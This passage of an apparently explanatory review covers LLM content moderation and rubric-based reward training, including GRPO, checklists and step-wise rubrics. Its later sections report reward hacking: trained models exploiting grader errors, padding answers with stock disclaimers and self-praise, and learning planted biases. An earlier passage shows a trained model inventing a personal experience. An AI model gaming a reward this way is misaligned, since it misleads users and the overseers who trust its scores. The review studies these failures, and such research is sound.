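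Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to help produce the reference labels, which they treated as correct. The model scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as how closely the text described a procedure, and the researchers chose thresholds for turning the scores into labels. Five people also labelled 200 of the texts, and their majority labels matched the reference labels 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the criterion. Errors in the reference labels are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. But the tested models never saw the thresholds, so some of the apparent failures to follow a criterion may have been differences in strictness.

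This supports part of Keydar's claim, that models can judge content by its general harmfulness instead of the stated criterion. It doesn't show that they must, and CoPE's results suggest that training can reduce the problem. When a model grades with a rubric, it may base its score for every criterion on one overall judgement of the answer, like the halo effect in essay scoring. A developer can check for this with answers that should pass one criterion and fail another, such as answer C about the father's fall, which names the warning sign but gives no advice.

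### Instructions compared with examples

A developer can also show a model past decisions instead of explaining the policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They built ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. Two of the researchers labelled each post as safe or unsafe, agreeing with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled their disagreements.

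For the instructions, the researchers used Bluesky's definitions of its labels, the reasons behind its policy, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules it gives its moderators, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, a company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. For the examples, they used ten posts that Bluesky had given each label, plus ten safe posts.

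The best model, Gemini 3.5, did equally well either way:

| Posts | Harmful posts | F1 with full policy | F1 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Already moderated by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Similar to moderated posts, but left alone | 34.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The scores for random posts are imprecise because fewer than 30 of the 1,000 were harmful, but the results for the other two groups agree. Adding examples made labelling 2.7 times as expensive with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as expensive with GPT-5.6, because the model has to process all the examples' images with every new post. Several of the smaller models also did worse with examples.

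Better examples might have outperformed the written rules. The examples were Bluesky's own moderation decisions, and the researchers judged about 16% of its moderated posts to be safe, so some of the examples were probably wrong. The choice of posts also mattered. Typical examples of each label worked best, while using the moderated posts most similar to the new one made models flag too much. One likely reason is that the model saw many similar posts that Bluesky had moderated but no equally similar posts that were fine. Pairs of near-identical posts, one acceptable and one not, would show where the line is.

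Detailed rules helped mainly by making models flag fewer posts. With only the label definitions, models flagged far more of the random posts than people did, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number they flagged. This fits the experience of Facebook and YouTube, where much of the text added to the rules consisted of exceptions.

Models trained specifically for safety did worse than general-purpose ones. On random posts, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with its own fixed list of harms and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. Training a model to accept different policies doesn't necessarily make it apply them well. Shieldstral, which was trained this way, scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its general counterpart.

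Two good models given the full policy sometimes applied it differently. For example, Gemma 4 labelled a crude insult about Christ as intolerance, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it as merely rude. Two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements and judged which model had made the better decision. Their own agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.27, although people had agreed well on the whole set of posts. The policy was often unclear to people too in the cases that divided the models.

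### Defensible decisions

If a policy permits two decisions, it seems unfair to count one as an error just because a moderator chose the other. O'Herlihy and Català make this argument in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), drawing on their work at Reddit. They propose checking whether the written rules support a decision, instead of whether it matches a human label.

In their method, one model decides whether to remove or approve a post. A second model, the auditor, receives the post, the rules, past decisions and the first model's decision. It has to cite a rule, say whether the rules could also justify the opposite decision, and then put the decision in one of three classes. A decision is robustly defensible if a rule clearly authorises it, plausibly defensible if the rules are ambiguous but could support it, and indefensible otherwise. Two measures follow:

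Defensibility Index = robustly or plausibly defensible decisions / all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite could also be justified / all decisions

O'Herlihy and Català applied these measures to a random sample of 26,902 past decisions and to a "balanced" sample of 19,899 that included more contested cases.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
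| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Defensible share of the model's missed removals | 79.8% | 80.6% |

They conclude that agreement with moderators badly understates how well the model follows the rules. However, the gap of 33 to 47 percentage points between F1 and the Defensibility Index is misleading, because F1 for removals excludes posts that both the model and the moderators approved, while the Defensibility Index includes them. In the balanced sample, the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 decisions, so they agreed on 66%. Comparing that agreement rate with the Defensibility Index of 87.3% reduces the gap from 33 points to 21.

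Approvals are also easier to defend than removals, because a removal needs a rule that authorises it, while an approval needs only the absence of a violation. If both the model and the auditor miss a violation, the approval looks defensible. In a separate test with false justifications, every one that went undetected was for approving a post that should have been removed.

The Ambiguity Index is also flawed, because it counts some decisions as ambiguous that may simply be wrong. When the auditor marked a decision as indefensible, it nearly always marked the opposite decision as justifiable, as one would expect if the first was wrong. These cases probably make up about a third of the index's value in the random sample.

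The results depend on the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and inexpensive model. O'Herlihy and Català had it judge 100 cases 1,000 times each, half of them chosen because its verdict had changed before. In 44 cases, it called the decision indefensible in more than 10% but less than 90% of the runs. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings from 121 people, but that comparison covered only 30 cases.

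Their first argument against the charge of circularity reverses the effect of bias. An auditor biased towards the first model would produce a high Defensibility Index, not a low one as they say. The index they found was high.

The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment with r/AskReddit, a large subreddit with unusually thorough rules. The auditor judged the same 37,286 decisions three times, seeing more of the rules each time.

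| Rules shown to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Titles and short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 98.1% | 7.4% |

Short descriptions removed most of the ambiguity that the auditor reported, and pages of further detail added little. This is encouraging for anyone writing guidelines, though human raters might benefit from different details. The Defensibility Index barely changed, and it was very high (97.4%) even when decisions were judged against a list of titles. Vague rules make almost any decision defensible, so a developer could raise the index by making the policy worse, and the index means little without a measure of ambiguity alongside it.

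O'Herlihy and Català suggest automating moderation only in communities where the Defensibility Index is at least 90% and the Ambiguity Index at most 15%. In past data, that would have covered 78.6% of decisions and lowered the share of automated decisions that were indefensible from 5.66% to 2.72%. Some improvement was inevitable, because the same auditor's verdicts were used both to select the communities and to measure the result. Still, the proposal resembles the argument in *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) that a model's main value lies less in greater accuracy than in tasks such as separating hard cases from easy ones, so that people can focus on the hard ones.

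When two raters disagree about an answer, a developer can ask other people whether the rubric's wording supports each label, even without an AI auditor. Similarly, Tai and Li's reviewers check whether a written rule settles a disputed item.

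## Using rubric scores to train models

Developers can use rubric scores to train a model as well as to measure it. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward, the number the model is trained to increase. Rubrics make this possible for requests that have no single correct answer for software to check, such as the one about the father's fall.

### The training loop

Most recent work on rubric rewards uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8, 16 or 32. A model grader scores each answer with the rubric, and the algorithm compares every score with the rest of the group:

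Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the words of that answer slightly more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The updated model answers new prompts, and the cycle repeats, typically hundreds of times. Developers often add a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

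GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so it will reinforce a poor answer if the others are worse. The model also learns nothing from a prompt when every answer gets the same score. For this reason, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends rewards that differ whenever answers differ in quality and that preserve partial credit. Rubrics meet both requirements fairly well. For example, the fall rubric's four yes/no criteria allow 16 combinations of labels and 13 different totals, while a right-or-wrong check allows only two scores.

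Answers that meet different criteria can still get the same total. Answers B and C have 5 points each, so GRPO would reinforce them equally, although only B tells the user to get help. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with the kind of statistical model that testing bodies use for exam questions. The model estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how well it separates good answers from bad ones, then estimates an answer's quality from its whole pattern of labels.

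### From learned preferences to written criteria

The older approach uses a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to predict their choices and to give any new answer a single score. People don't have to say what makes an answer good, which helps when they can recognise quality but not define it. But the reward model may learn to favour length or formatting, and a developer can't correct this by editing written criteria. With a rubric, the developer can read and change the criteria, but someone has to write them and the grader has to apply them to every answer.

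Researchers used written principles to train models before they used rubrics. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless using a short list of principles instead of human labels of harm. A model judged answers by these principles, and its preferences replaced people's. They did this partly to avoid collecting new labels every time the goal changed.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) came closer to a rubric. It starts from the instructions a company might give to human raters. For a request that the model should refuse, a simplified rule gives 7 to an answer with a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. The rule takes off a point for each fault, such as judgmental language, and gives 1 to any answer with prohibited content. The researchers broke such rules into separate propositions about an answer,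 fitted a formula that turns them into a safety score, and combined that score with the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness. These rules covered whole types of request, but from 2025 researchers increasingly used criteria written for each prompt.

### Turning labels into a reward

One common formula gives credit for each positive criterion that an answer meets and for each error that it avoids:

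r = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of errors avoided) / total weight, ignoring signs

The fall rubric has 10 positive points and a 4-point penalty, so the total is 14, counting the penalty. The alternative formula subtracts the penalty and divides by the positive points alone, here 10. *RuACT* (2026) notes that HealthBench scores work this way. The table applies both formulas to a group of four answers.

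| Answer | Divided by 14 | Divided by 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three positive criteria, avoids the error | 14/14 = 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.07 |
| Meets the first two, avoids the error | 12/14 = 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Meets all three, but says waiting is safe | 10/14 = 0.71 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Empty | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0 | −1.60 |

Both formulas give the same advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Adding the same constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, therefore doesn't change the result. Training on this group would still strongly discourage the empty answer, even though it scores 4/14.

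The choice of divisor matters when a developer uses the scores in other ways. If the software raises negative totals to zero, dividing by 10 gives answer D the same score as the empty answer, so training does not favour silence over dangerous advice. If the developer uses raw scores, perhaps to combine them with another reward, dividing by 14 still rewards evasive answers, while dividing by 10 gives them zero, which encourages the model to say something useful.

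Under either formula, an answer can offset an error with points from other criteria. The third answer in the table might tell the user to have the father seen tonight and then add that waiting would be safe too. If the group didn't include the best answer, the third answer's advantage would rise from 0 to 0.39, and training would make this contradictory advice more likely. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises simple sums for ignoring such connections between criteria.

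A larger penalty would help. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) notes that rubrics list many things an answer should contain but few that it should avoid, so adding content usually raises the score. Its method uses a model to increase the penalty for each error until it is at least as large as the points the answer could gain from the criteria that the error undermines. If the penalty for calling the wait safe were 10 points, the contradictory answer would score no better than an empty one.

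### Rubrics as Rewards

The best-known test of the idea is *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used about 40,000 rubrics for medicine and science to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

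The researchers compared explicit aggregation, which adds up separate labels, with implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. In explicit aggregation, the weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Other models were trained without prompt-specific rubrics. In one version the grader rated answers from 1 to 10 with no guidance, in another it compared them with a reference answer, and in a third it used the same four general criteria, including concision, for every prompt.

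Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with unguided ratings, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain on a starting score of 35% would be about 2.5 percentage points. The four general criteria did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues say this is because the general criteria missed what each prompt required.

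A smaller experiment helps to show where the gain comes from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without guidance | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

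Compared with unguided ratings, showing the grader a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the grader what a good answer contained. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference-answer method, but the difference was 0.3 points.

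The success of implicit aggregation fits this reading. The grader benefited from seeing the criteria, but the model trained better when the grader combined them by its own judgment than when a formula did. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional didn't hurt the score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Elsewhere in the paper, a run with what looks like much the same set-up as the 37.2% run scored 35.9%, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

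Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are bad at predicting which errors matter. The wording may also have contributed. They say they phrased pitfalls positively, so that meeting one is good, but a sample pitfall about treating a patient's acidosis reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A grader that took this literally would mark it as met when an answer left out the risks, and if meeting it earned points, the model would be rewarded for the omission.

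### Checklists

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to ordinary requests. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had four small models answer each one. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used these answers to write yes/no questions covering the ways an answer could fail, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100.

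The grader scored each item from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. For requirements that software can check, such as using a letter at least three times, the larger model also wrote a short program, and the program's result counted for half of the item's score. Grading took about four days on eight high-end graphics cards.

The researchers used direct preference optimization rather than GRPO. This method trains a model to favour the better of two answers, without a separate reward model. The model being trained wrote both answers to each instruction in advance, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. This setup makes it easy to compare sources of reward, because only the choice of the better answer changes.

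| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Same grader, no checklist | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.9 | 68.0 |
| IFEval, lenient | 75.0 | 77.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

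IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model obeys detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give it more general requests and compare its answers with another model's. The most useful comparison is between the two middle columns. The same grader gave 25 scores per judgment in both, and the model improved on every benchmark with the checklist but on none without it. This is better evidence for written criteria than the comparison with Skywork, a reward model. Skywork did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too broad, although checklists clearly did better on following instructions.

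Skywork was also much better than the checklists at predicting which of two answers people had preferred, but it gave less consistent results when used for training. The checklists were particularly bad at predicting preferences about safety, and Viswanathan and colleagues say they did not design them to replace safety training. When the larger model wrote the checklists from the instruction without seeing any answers, the trained model met all of FollowBench's constraints 72.8% of the time instead of 75.3%.

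### Rubric anchors

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, tried rubrics on qualities that are harder to specify, such as creativity and empathy. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, collected more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on a little over 5,000 prompts. They left out prompts on which the model already scored very high, because it had little left to learn from them, and those on which it scored very low, because they might be noisy.

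Their reward adds further rules to a weighted sum. If an answer fails a critical criterion, a veto cancels all its other points, so the contradictory answer about the father's fall would score zero. Another rule gives diminishing returns for excelling on one criterion, so that an answer can't make up for being cold by being more polished.

The model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The biggest gain was 13 points, on Judgemark, and the average gain on the other six was 3.9. Huang and colleagues say the training preserved the model's general abilities. This is mostly right, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 63.8 to 59.4, and its score on GPQA-Diamond fell by 2.7 points. Their main comparison is with the model before training, so it doesn't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of extra training on similar prompts.

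Training on one type of rubric could also make the model worse at what another type measured. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered its scores on two tests of following instructions by about 6 points each, while training only on instructions lowered its score for emotional intelligence by 2.2. Huang and colleagues call this a "seesaw effect". To deal with it, they trained on instructions first and creative tasks afterwards, but they don't claim that this is the best solution.

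One example from Huang and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of construct. A rubric for a "plain narrative" style asked for short sentences, restraint and no trace of artificial "AI-speak". A user asked when the model had felt most alive. The original model answered that it has no personal experiences, while the trained model described a solo trek in the Swiss Alps, during which "my body was a symphony of ache". Huang and colleagues present the trained model's answer as more human and expressive. However, the answer isn't very plain, and *EUDAIMONIA* would count it as a violation because its rubrics forbid chatbots from inventing a personal life.

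*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) later compared Huang's released model with one trained from the same base using its own method, which writes new criteria for each prompt and adds programs that check firm requirements. It reports that only its own model improved on every benchmark. The comparison appears in a paper proposing a rival method, but it supports the view that rubric rewards help reliably only when they are built well.

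### Rewarding separate steps

GRPO normally gives every word of an answer the same advantage, even when part of the answer is wrong. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that, in a sample of about 1,000 mathematics solutions, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with the right final answer were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with the wrong final answer were right. Training would reinforce those wrong steps and discourage those right ones.

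Their remedy is to have the grader label each criterion with the step it applies to. The algorithm then compares the rubric score for step 2, for example, with the step 2 scores in the model's other solutions, and applies the resulting advantage only to the words of that step. It separately calculates the ordinary advantage for getting the final answer right, and adds the two. One weakness is that two solutions may divide the work differently, so step 2 in one may have little to do with step 2 in the other.

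The researchers tested the method on six mathematics benchmarks, using final answers only:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Final answer only (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| One rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric scores for separate steps | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Adding a rubric score for the whole solution raised results by at most 1.7 points over training on final answers alone. Scoring steps separately added 5.3 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger one. This is some of the cleanest evidence for rubric rewards, because the test doesn't use a model to grade quality. However, it comes from mathematics, where the reward also included a check of the final answer.

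Xie and colleagues also report that 46.7% of solutions had both a correct answer and entirely correct reasoning, up from 34.5% with whole-solution scoring. The test used one attempt at each of 30 problems, so the difference is between 14 solutions and 10.

### Grading with a source document

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, gave the grader information that the model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, didn't have. A model wrote questions from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Llama had to answer from memory, while the grader checked its answers against the passage.

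They argue that scoring criteria separately also makes the reward steadier. If the grader's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, a weighted rubric reduces noise as much as M equally weighted criteria would, where

M = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The absolute values of the fall rubric's weights are 5, 3, 2 and 4, so M is 196/54, or about 3.6. This means the four criteria average out grading errors nearly as well as four equally weighted ones would. But a grader with a halo effect makes the same error on every criterion, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that such errors don't average out.

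On new questions with rubrics from the same process, the model's score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Training it to imitate written answers had raised the score to only 41.8%. The gains were far smaller on other tests. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, both mathematics tests, and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA questions have four options, so the original model did no better than guessing, and some of that gain could come from learning to answer in the expected format.

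### How the gains are measured

Bhattarai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to grade answers both during training and in the final test, and the same generator produced the rubrics for both. A model trained this way could learn to produce answers that this grader scores highly. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did only one training run and did not check the grader's scores against those of people or other models.

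*Rubrics as Rewards* has a milder version of the problem. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, so the model could not simply have learned the patterns in GPT-4o's rubrics. But GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing. The models trained without rubrics had the same grader, so comparing against them is fairer than comparing against an untrained model. *Rubricon* likewise used one grader, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for training and for a test with expert-written rubrics. The model trained on its rubrics did better than the one trained on its strongest competitor's rubrics at every point measured.

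The table compares gains on tests that rely mainly on a model grader with gains on tests that have fixed answers or that software can check.

| | Graded by a model | Fixed answers or software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, compared with unguided ratings | up to 31% (relative) | up to 7% (relative) |
| Bhattarai and colleagues, compared with the original model | 45.6 points | 0.9 to 8.7 points |
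| Viswanathan and colleagues, compared with the original model | 2.7 to 6.0 points | 0.1 to 2.3 points |
| Huang and colleagues, compared with the original model | 4.1 to 6.2 points | −4.3 to 6.3 points |

Gains are mostly larger when a model does the grading. Some of that difference may be real, because training a model to give fuller medical answers wouldn't necessarily improve its answers to multiple-choice physics questions. But Bhattarai's 45.6-point gain is weak evidence of a better model, and the smaller gains in the right-hand column are stronger evidence.

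Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rubric rewards, and its average score on 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Even this small gain may be partly an artefact, because they had used the same prompts to choose the best version of the model, which tends to inflate the score. The answers also became a third shorter, so the model wasn't scoring higher by writing more.

Several newer studies separate training from testing more carefully. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does not use the training grader for evaluation, and *RuACT* grades the same answers with two additional models. The test rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) share no criteria with the training rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) adjusts its comparisons for length and style. For one of its models, a competing method had the higher win rate until this adjustment reversed the order.

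The amount of training also matters, because a model's score may fall as training continues. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak grader reached its best HealthBench score after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. A model trained with a stronger grader was still improving at the end of training.

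## How trained models exploit rubrics

During training, a model can learn to score higher on a rubric without giving better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and with rubrics it can happen in two ways. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. For example, if the grader counted answer C's warning about confusion after a fall as urgent advice, the model would learn that a warning is enough. Or the grader may apply every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters. The fall rubric doesn't penalise invented facts, so an answer could earn all 10 points while recommending a medical test that doesn't exist.

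A better grader can fix only the first problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, measured both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to grade the model's answers to 300 test prompts. Training did not use the panel's labels.

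### Credit for unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the one before. They then calculated how many of these new credits the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 40 points, and all three panel models reject criteria worth 10 of those points, the exploitation rate is 25%.

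| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong grader | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training with the weak grader helped at first. On medical prompts, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in 250 steps, then stopped improving while the weak grader's score kept rising. The researchers repeated this run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same 25 percentage points.

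The exploitation rate reflects random grading mistakes as well as what the model has learned to exploit. A grader that makes random mistakes will newly credit some unmet criteria at every checkpoint, even if the model hasn't changed. As real improvements run out, those mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits, so the rate rises. The stalled panel score and the later fall in the model's HealthBench score are stronger evidence of hacking.

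Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates conservative, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it. But the panel was hardly more accurate than the strong grader. On a separate set of medical answers labelled by experts, the panel's unanimous verdicts had a macro F1 of 80.5, compared with 80.2 for the strong grader and 76.3 for the weak one. The strong grader's 15–21% rate may therefore include credits that the panel was wrong to reject. The finding about the weak grader is safer, because the panel outscored that grader by a wider margin.

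### Three kinds of grading error

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the grader and the panel and described what had gone wrong in each case. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
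|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Advises urgent assessment and explains why" | "Take him to an emergency department tonight." |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Advises urgent assessment" | "Confusion after a fall can be serious." |
| Treating a related topic or idea as the required claim | 29.4% | "States that blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely" | "Many older people take blood thinners." |

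The grading instructions already required the models to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing, so splitting compound criteria would probably help more than repeating the instruction. More explicit wording might reduce the second kind of error.

The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect fundamental limits of grading with rubrics. This claim goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI made both graders and they may share weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 that the grader had failed and asked it to explain why, so it could not conclude that the grader was right.

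### Higher scores for worse answers

The researchers studied the second problem by comparing the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong grader. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

The panel also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated the comparison with prompts from HealthBench.

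| Quality | Original | Trained | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The panel agreed that the trained model's answers met more of the criteria, so the strong grader was not the main problem here.

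However, the judges that preferred the original were also models, and their prompt listed the first five qualities in the table and described what different scores meant. They also had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalized the kind of answer that the trained model tended to write. No people compared the answers, and some patients might have preferred the longer ones.

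The preference for the original was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, at about 57% excluding ties. The 78.4% figure is therefore only a rough guide to how much worse the answers became. The loss of accuracy seems the most worrying result, because judging accuracy depends less on taste than judging conciseness does.

### More credit for including than for avoiding

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics themselves encouraged long answers. They had a model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be false, misleading or padded.

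During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. As *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* points out, a model can meet a criterion like "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider" by adding a stock sentence, without reasoning about safety. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

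The researchers also tracked the answers to each prompt through training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting avoidance criteria had almost no correlation with length. The share of claims that were incorrect was nearly unrelated to how many inclusion criteria an answer met, which suggests that the longer answers contained more errors mostly because they made more claims.

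This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Length and rubric scores both rose during training, and something else, such as a grader that was too generous to long answers, could have caused both. Testing the explanation would require training the same model on rubrics that give more weight to avoiding errors and checking whether its answers stayed shorter and more accurate.

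HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced than the ones the trained model learned from, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on avoidance. The model's ratings fell less on HealthBench's prompts, but that balance can't explain the smaller drop, because the model didn't train on HealthBench's rubrics.

### Planted biases

In ordinary training, a grader may have several biases at once, and nobody knows which of them the model has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training environment with a bias they had planted themselves. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded answers with the rubric. A second copy looked for a chosen feature and added a bonus if the answer contained it:

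reward = rubric score + 0.5b

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The researchers could then see when the reward went up but the rubric score did not.

Researchers tested four planted features: particular words, good wishes to the user, a particular layout, and self-praise. Self-praise also appears when no one has planted it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports that Huang and colleagues saw models add lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led graders to judge the advice relevant.

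Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table shows the training step at which this began.

| Planted feature | Following instructions | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Good wishes | did not happen | 68 |
| Layout | 301 | did not happen |
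| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

How soon the model exploits a feature seems to depend on how often that feature appears in good answers at the start. In the first 60 steps, the odds that a successful answer contained self-praise were about half the odds for an unsuccessful one, so rewarding good answers discouraged self-praise at first. The particular words were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the model exploited them much sooner. This explanation is tentative because there were only six runs.

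Self-praise was the slowest to appear but harmed performance the most. Training on health prompts without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and to 43.2 with a bonus for good wishes, and it fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

A fixed bonus for one feature is probably easier to learn than the subtler biases of a real grader. However, the model found the features in the same order when the researchers made the bonus smaller or larger.

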